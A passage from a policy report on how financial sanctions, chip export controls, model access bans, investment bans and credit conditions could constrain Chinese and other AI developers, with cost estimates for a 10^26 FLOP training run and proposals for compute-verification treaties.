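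Few banks would risk losing their access to dollars for one customer. If a Malaysian bank earns $1 million a year from the developer and $200 million from business that needs dollars, even a 1% chance of losing its dollar account costs it an average of $2 million a year. It will drop the developer, and so will every other bank that makes the same calculation. The United States can apply this pressure without the Malaysian government's agreement.

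The threat works because so few countries supply financial services. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies control 80 to 90% or more of these services in many countries. With their low elasticity for finance, the price formula implies that costs rise about eightfold if a coalition with an 80% share withdraws, and about 19-fold if its share is 90%. These are averages for a whole economy, but a Chinese developer that sells to Chinese customers and pays Chinese staff can do nearly all its business through Chinese banks in yuan. It needs dollars mainly for foreign chips, foreign data centers and foreign customers.

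### Pressing banks or governments

Washington could also threaten the Malaysian government and leave it to make its own banks and data centers comply. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) work out when a great power gains more by threatening foreign companies than by threatening their government.

A great power can more easily pressure companies to give up a product if the product becomes more useful as more people use it. If one bank stops using a Chinese payment system, the system becomes a little less useful to every other bank, but no bank considers this effect on the others when deciding whether to leave. The great power can therefore persuade banks one at a time, and each departure makes the next easier to obtain. A government would consider the total loss to its country and ask for more in return for leaving.

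The companies a great power can hurt financially may not be the ones whose behaviour it wants to change. Suppose a country's data centers earn $3 billion a year from Chinese customers and would lose only $1 billion without access to dollars. They would ignore a threat made against them alone. But if the country's exporters would lose another $10 billion, threatening to cut off the whole country puts $11 billion at risk and gives its government a good reason to order the data centers to comply.

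In the theory, a great power does better to threaten companies when it already has strong leverage over the ones it cares about, as the United States has over international banks. It does better to threaten the government when its leverage is over other companies, or when it sees the unwanted product as very harmful. The model is not based on data, and it assumes that a government does nothing to protect its companies from foreign threats, which would be a poor description of China.

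### Lessons from Huawei and Russia

A government can learn about a foreign company's business from the banks that handle its payments, as the United States did with Huawei. American prosecutors accused the company of misleading banks about its business in Iran and so causing them to unknowingly handle payments that broke sanctions. Much of the evidence came from HSBC, which the United States had pressed to disclose its dealings with Huawei. Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in December 2018.

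The United States did not impose blocking sanctions on Huawei itself. It put the company on the Entity List in 2019 and later barred Americans from investing in its securities, but foreign banks could still serve it. Huawei's phone business then shrank because the company could not get advanced chips, not because it lost banking services. The business recovered as Huawei found Chinese suppliers, and being able to make ordinary payments helped the company fund the research.

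The United States and its allies imposed the full measures on Russia in 2022. They blocked most of the largest Russian banks, removed several from SWIFT and froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves. Preparations Russia had made since 2014 reduced the damage, and it kept selling oil and buying electronics, often through China.

In December 2023 President Biden authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Large Chinese banks began refusing Russian customers, even for payments in yuan, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. The threat of sanctions delayed trade with Russia and made it more expensive, but trade recovered as smaller banks with no dollar business took over the payments, and the two countries' trade for the whole of 2024 was a record.

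An AI developer needs to make far fewer payments than Russian arms makers do, so a single small bank could handle all of them, which could make sanctions easier to evade. But the developer's largest suppliers abroad are cloud companies and chip sellers with much to lose in the United States, and they would refuse a blocked customer however it offered to pay.

### Alternative payment systems

China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System in 2015 to settle yuan payments directly between banks. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024. Most of that involves trade or investment with China, and a Malaysian company and a Brazilian one would still normally pay each other in dollars. China has also worked with Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong on a shared platform for central banks' digital currencies.

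None of these systems is close to replacing the dollar, but the price formula showed that even a small alternative takes away much of a coalition's power. A Chinese developer needs even less, just one way to pay each important supplier.

Suppliers' willingness to use an alternative payment system matters more than the system's capacity. A data center in Malaysia can accept yuan today, but it buys its Nvidia chips in dollars and under American licences. Alternative payment systems will weaken sanctions on AI developers only when the sellers of chips and cloud services also stop depending on the United States.

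The euro area is also preparing a digital currency to rely less on American payment companies. If it succeeds, the United States and its allies would together still control the same share of world finance, but the United States would need its allies' consent more often. Each country that leaves a payment network also makes it slightly less useful to the remaining members, which encourages them to leave too.

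### AI developers under financial sanctions

The United States has used milder financial measures against several companies that develop AI, and full blocking sanctions against at least one outside China.

| Company | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | August 2020 order banning transactions with it over TikTok | Federal judges stopped the order before it took full effect |
| Xiaomi | January 2021 ban on American investment | A judge suspended the ban in March, and the government removed the company in May |
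| SenseTime | December 2021 ban on American investment | It postponed its Hong Kong listing, then raised about $740 million without American buyers |
| Sberbank (Russia) | April 2022 blocking sanctions | It released its GigaChat model a year later |

SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, is the clearest test of an investment ban. The US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it on the day it was due to set the price for its share offering. Within weeks, SenseTime had replaced the lost American buyers, largely with Chinese state-backed funds, and completed the offering at the bottom of its original price range. The ban delayed the offering and may have lowered the price.

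Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, has trained language models while under blocking sanctions, which shows that a company can do so if it has domestic funding. Its GigaChat models have never been near the frontier, but the blocking sanctions are only one reason. Russia has also been under a strict ban on advanced chips, and many of its engineers have emigrated.

The United States had not blocked any leading Chinese language-model developer by early December 2026, but its threats have become more explicit. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. The COINS Act also gives the president new authority to impose sanctions on certain Chinese companies in the defence and surveillance sectors, though Egan and colleagues doubt that this adds much to the broad powers he already had.

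### Why Washington has held back

Many Americans own shares in the likely targets. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration considered banning investment in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, but dropped the idea after the Treasury objected that a ban would disrupt the markets. Blocking sanctions would go further, because they would freeze shares already held by American pension and index funds as well as stop new purchases. Sanctions on Moonshot and DeepSeek would cause much less disruption because both companies are private, but Alibaba owns a large part of Moonshot and would be drawn into any dispute.

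American companies also use Chinese models. A bank or software firm that pays Alibaba for access to Qwen would have to stop at once if the Treasury blocked Alibaba. It is unclear whether the company could keep running a copy of the published weights, because the emergency powers law does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and weights that anyone can download might qualify. The judges who protected TikTok in 2020 relied partly on that limit.

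The administration has been considering gentler measures. Holland & Knight cites a November 2026 Reuters report that officials had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would discourage some customers without freezing any assets.

China could retaliate by reimposing its controls on rare earths. A 2021 Chinese law also lets the country's companies sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against them, so an international bank with branches in Shanghai would face penalties in one country for obeying the other. Secondary sanctions on a large Chinese bank would be even more dangerous, because banks around the world owe it money and depend on its payments.

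Blocking would also add little to chip controls. It would stop a developer from paying for foreign chips and data centers, but the November 2026 rule already restricts both, with less risk to the financial system. Sanctions would be most useful against smuggling intermediaries, such as trading companies in Singapore or Hong Kong. These companies need dollars to buy servers, have few American shareholders, and matter little to Beijing. They are also easy to replace, so the Treasury would have to keep finding new ones.

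## One developer under each control

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model using 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and seven times that of Qwen3-Max. It rents chips in Malaysia, trains partly on the outputs of American models, has some American shareholders and pays foreign suppliers in dollars. Washington could therefore use any of its controls against the developer. The prices below are real prices from late 2026.

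### The price of the run

At the H100's 16-bit speed and the usual 40% utilization, the developer needs

10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 70 million H100-hours

To finish in 90 days, it needs 32,500 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, so the run would cost about $192 million. At the median advertised price, $3.53, it would cost $248 million. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82, close to the lower price. The developer must also pay staff and buy data. If chips are 60% of the total (an assumption), the whole project costs $320 million.

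### Losing foreign chips

The run needs about 43 times the computing capacity at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence, so the developer would have to leave Malaysia. A 90-day run that began the day the rule took effect could barely finish within the transition period, but a developer starting in 2027 would have to find chips in its home country.

| Hardware | Price per chip | Chips for 90 days | Cost |
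|---|---|---|---|
| H100, rented abroad | $2.74 an hour | 32,500 | $192 million |
| B300, rented in the US | $7.19 an hour | 14,300 | $222 million |
| H100, rented in China | $2.14 an hour | 32,500 | $150 million |
| H20, rented in China | $1.11 an hour | 217,000 | $520 million |
| B300, bought on China's grey market | $375,000 | 14,300 | $5.4 billion, but the buyer keeps the chips |

The Chinese rents, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, come from Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* and Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. The B300 prices come from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays interviews by the *South China Morning Post* with three Chinese resellers. Every row assumes 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic,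 at which a B300 does about 2.3 times the work of an H100. (The B300's TPP is higher than this suggests because it comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for inference.)

An H100 rents for less in China than abroad, partly because the Chinese price is for servers leased by the month. That price is also for small quantities. Shanghai Metals Market described an offer of 128 H100 servers, or 1,024 chips, on a five-year lease. The developer would need about 32 such batches, preferably in one place. A Shanghai data center executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) said that China has a surplus and a shortage at the same time, because idle chips are often the wrong model or in the wrong region.

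The shortage has made the newest chips more expensive in China, where a B300 costs 2.5 to 4 times as much as in the United States. Much of the increase came before the November rule, since the price of an eight-chip server rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April and 22 million by late November. Demand was also rising worldwide. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents had risen 160% since January. But after the rule, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% in China, according to one reseller, while American rents were about 7% lower than in October, as operators in Southeast Asia offered for sale chips they could no longer rent to Chinese customers.

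The developer could also use Huawei's chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, the average chip has 59% of an H100's computing power. The run would therefore take about 55,000 Huawei chips if Huawei's software worked as well as Nvidia's. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. But according to Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, Huawei was still testing its large training systems and did not expect to ship them in volume until around the turn of the year.

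Huawei's chips are further along at serving customers. DeepSeek announced in December that the chips already handle heavy traffic for its V4.1-Flash model and that each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*. That is about eight times the hourly rent of an H100 in China, but the earnings figure is DeepSeek's own and measures revenue, not profit.

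China as a whole has more than enough chips for this run. Its companies own the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, and the run needs about 3% of them for three months. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 16%, and a run five times larger than that would need 81%. The chip controls therefore cannot prevent a 10^26 run that Beijing or a large company makes a priority. They limit how many such runs China can carry out at once, and how soon it can attempt much bigger ones.

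### Losing models, investors and dollars

If American developers then closed its accounts, the developer would save the roughly $480,000 that a large distillation campaign costs but lose access to the best models to distill. It would have to distill weaker Chinese models instead, and would probably get a weaker model or need longer to train an equally good one.

Losing its American shareholders would matter less to the developer, since it could replace their money, perhaps after a few weeks' delay. Finally, blocking sanctions would stop its dollar payments, but by then it would have few foreign bills left to pay.

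The price formula gives a rough measure of each loss. For chips, the table uses Nvidia's 55% share of the AI cards sold in China in 2025 and the 95% share it claims to have had before the controls. For models, it uses 39%, the share left after Chinese open-weight models took 61% of usage among OpenRouter's top models. The 37% for investors is an upper limit from older deals. Figures marked "assumed" are illustrative.

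| Input lost | Coalition share w | Elasticity s | Price factor | Input's share of project cost (assumed) | Rise in project cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, low case | 55% | 3 (assumed) | 1.5 | 60% | 30% |
| Foreign chips, high case | 95% | 3 (assumed) | 4.5 | 60% | 210% |
| American models | 39% | 6 (assumed) | 1.1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| American investors | 37% | 50 (assumed) | 1.01 | 100% | 1% |
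| Dollar payments | 90% | 1.78 (Clayton and colleagues' estimate) | 19 | 1% | 18% |

In the high case for chips, the project's cost rises from $320 million to about $990 million. The grey-market premium for B300s lies between the two cases, and at s = 3 it corresponds to a coalition share of 84 to 94%. The comparison is rough because the formula gives the cost of the best available mix of chips, while the premium reflects the price of one smuggled product.

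The figure for dollar payments depends heavily on the order of events. If Washington imposed blocking sanctions while the developer was still in Malaysia, the developer would also lose its foreign chips.

### The controls compared

The table counts suppliers by government, not by firm.

| | Chips, bought or rented | Models | Investment | Dollar payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers | The US-led group, and China | The United States and China | Dozens of states | The United States; China offers a yuan system |
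| Closest substitute | Huawei chips, older or smuggled Nvidia chips | Open-weight models, some months behind | Parent companies, state funds, Hong Kong, the Gulf | Yuan payments through small banks |
| Time to take effect | At once for new sales, 90 days for existing rentals; a year or more for the effect on models | Hours for a service; no effect on published weights | The next funding round | The same day |
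| Time for the target to adapt | Many years | Days to change service; months to match quality | Weeks to months | Months for a few payments; years for a whole economy |
| Ease of detecting breaches | Large clusters are visible, diverted chips much less so | Very hard for copies; fake accounts hide some queries | Easy for announced deals, hard for nominees | Easy in dollars, hard in yuan |
| Cost to the sender | Low while other buyers are waiting, high later | High if its own customers lose access | Low | High if the target has American shareholders or large banks behind it |
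| Reversibility | Sales can resume, but buyers may have moved to Chinese chips | A service can return in a day; nobody can recall a copy | New deals can resume; contacts may have gone | Quick in law; trust returns slowly |

### How one control changes another

Chip controls reduce the value of copied weights, because whoever has the file still needs chips to serve many users. A Chinese research official quoted in Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) put China's model traffic on OpenRouter at 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November, or almost 200 million a second. Assuming one chip handles 5,000 tokens a second, serving that traffic takes about 39,000 chips. That is more chips than the training run needs, and they are needed all year. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's model use.

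Distillation saves a developer more money when chips are scarce. If training on an American model's answers lets the developer skip a tenth of its compute, it saves $19 million at the foreign rent, about 40 times the price of the answers. If chips cost 4.5 times as much, it saves $86 million. A government that tightens chip controls should therefore expect developers to use more fraudulent accounts to collect these answers.

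A Chinese company cannot buy an EUV machine while the Dutch government refuses a licence, but it can spend the money on a rival supplier. Freedom Bunker reports that China's technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and other domestic makers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the remote-access rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short run but speed up the development of alternatives, according to ServerNews. An investment ban does little to stop this because the money comes from Chinese customers.

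Lending can also expose smuggled chips, because lenders want to know what secures the loan. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* describes a Bloomberg investigation that found a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips for a $14 million loan. The filing with Chinese regulators gave the rack's serial number. Outside China, lenders may end up helping enforce the chip rules. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns companies that finance foreign data centers to check whether the new rule affects the borrower's contracts. A bank will hesitate to lend against chips if the borrower's main customer may soon need an American license.

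### A state without its own developer

A medium-sized country might only want to run a good model for its ministries and banks. Renting the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $1.5 million a year, if they were H100s at $2.74 an hour each. Smugglers can supply this few processors, so a chip ban would work poorly until the country tried to train large models or serve its whole population.

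A country that lost access to American models would have to switch to Chinese ones, which is easy if it has already stored the weights. It could even do this without its own chips. In November Huawei and its partners opened a $150 million cluster in Shantou, beside a landing station for undersea cables, to process foreign customers' requests in China and send back the results. But the Chinese operator could also cut the country off, and might see sensitive data.

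An investment ban would barely affect a country with no AI company to invest in, but blocking its banks would devastate its economy, which depends heavily on imports and has no large home market to fall back on. The threat to block them is therefore powerful, but far out of proportion to a dispute about AI.

### Agreements to slow every developer

A government that wants to slow all developers, including its own, needs its rivals in the coalition. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, so an agreement between them could cover most of it. An American limit that China did not join would mainly slow American companies.

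*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier training. The agreement would begin with a registry of individually numbered chips, then add random audits, then security features in the chips. Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one because many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers regulate has between 6 and 59.

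States that join get access to chips, which is most valuable to those that cannot make their own. As Huawei's chips improve, China has less reason to accept inspections in return for Nvidia chips. It has already refused most of the H200s it could have had without inspections.

An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras with today's technology, but proving what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, called compute accounting, a data center records every job, and inspectors re-run a sample on machines that both sides trust. The data center also shows that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a banned run to have taken place.

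In a country with 1 million H100s, inspectors would have to account for over 99% of the computing to rule out a single 10^26 FLOP training run. The chips provide 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and the run takes 70 million, or 0.8%. Inspectors would also have to cover small sites, because seven data centers with 5,000 chips each could finish the run in 90 days if the developer could train efficiently across them.

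Scher and Thiergart suggest making that kind of training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group but only slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' requests, which involve little data, but could not exchange the much larger updates that training requires. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods they examine need years of research.

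*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines chips that stop at a set number of operations with a global registry and production quotas. Experts would revise the limit, because better algorithms would make any fixed one obsolete. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^25 within two years to block equally capable models. Each reduction would bring more companies and data centers under inspection.

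The technology may also arrive late. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. A secure meter that counts a chip's operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so it would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the chip's owner could tamper with the count through its internal software. Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training.

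Ansari warns that these delays may outlast the period in which a few firms make nearly all advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections. But the controls also encourage China to build a separate chip industry, and a registry would miss chips made there unless China joined.

### Credit as a brake on the whole industry

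American laboratories have their own weak point in finance because, although one investor's money can replace another's, few investors can provide tens of billions of dollars at a time. OpenAI has promised its suppliers about $1.15 trillion over the next decade and has raised more than $170 billion in equity, according to Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom*. Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell to OpenAI, provided $80 billion of that equity. They have a strong reason to keep investing as long as their own investors allow it, because OpenAI would otherwise have less money to spend on their products.

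The companies that build data centers are borrowing more as their spending outpaces their earnings. The five largest are on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, owned by central banks.

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the same bank, finds that private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank, have lent AI companies more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing. It estimates that the total could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. On average, AI companies pay 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, almost the same as other borrowers. Lenders therefore treat them as ordinary risks, while share prices imply exceptional profits, so either the lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders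 expect too much.

A government could use this dependence to slow the industry, for example by making banks and insurers hold more capital against loans for data centers. If that raised the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by three percentage points, the borrower would pay $300 million more a year. Aldasoro and colleagues do not propose this. They are concerned with financial stability, and they judge the present risks moderate. Regulators would have trouble finding all the debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the same bank in March 2026, describes "shadow borrowing" through separate companies, which keeps the obligations largely off the technology companies' balance sheets. According to Quartz (2026), the bank's annual report adds that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

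An American credit squeeze would hurt independent American laboratories and the companies that rent chips to them the most. In October 2026 investors sold shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies with heavy debts, but Elon Musk said at about the same time that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in loans for chips and data centers. Google can pay for much of its computing from its other businesses, and Chinese developers can turn to state funds and state banks.

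The end of the AI investment boom would also be difficult to control. Aldasoro and colleagues find that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, and a fall in share prices could make the slowdown worse this time. Existing chips would keep running whoever owned them. If indebted data centers had to rent them out at half the current price, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $96 million, and developers who still had money could train more models.
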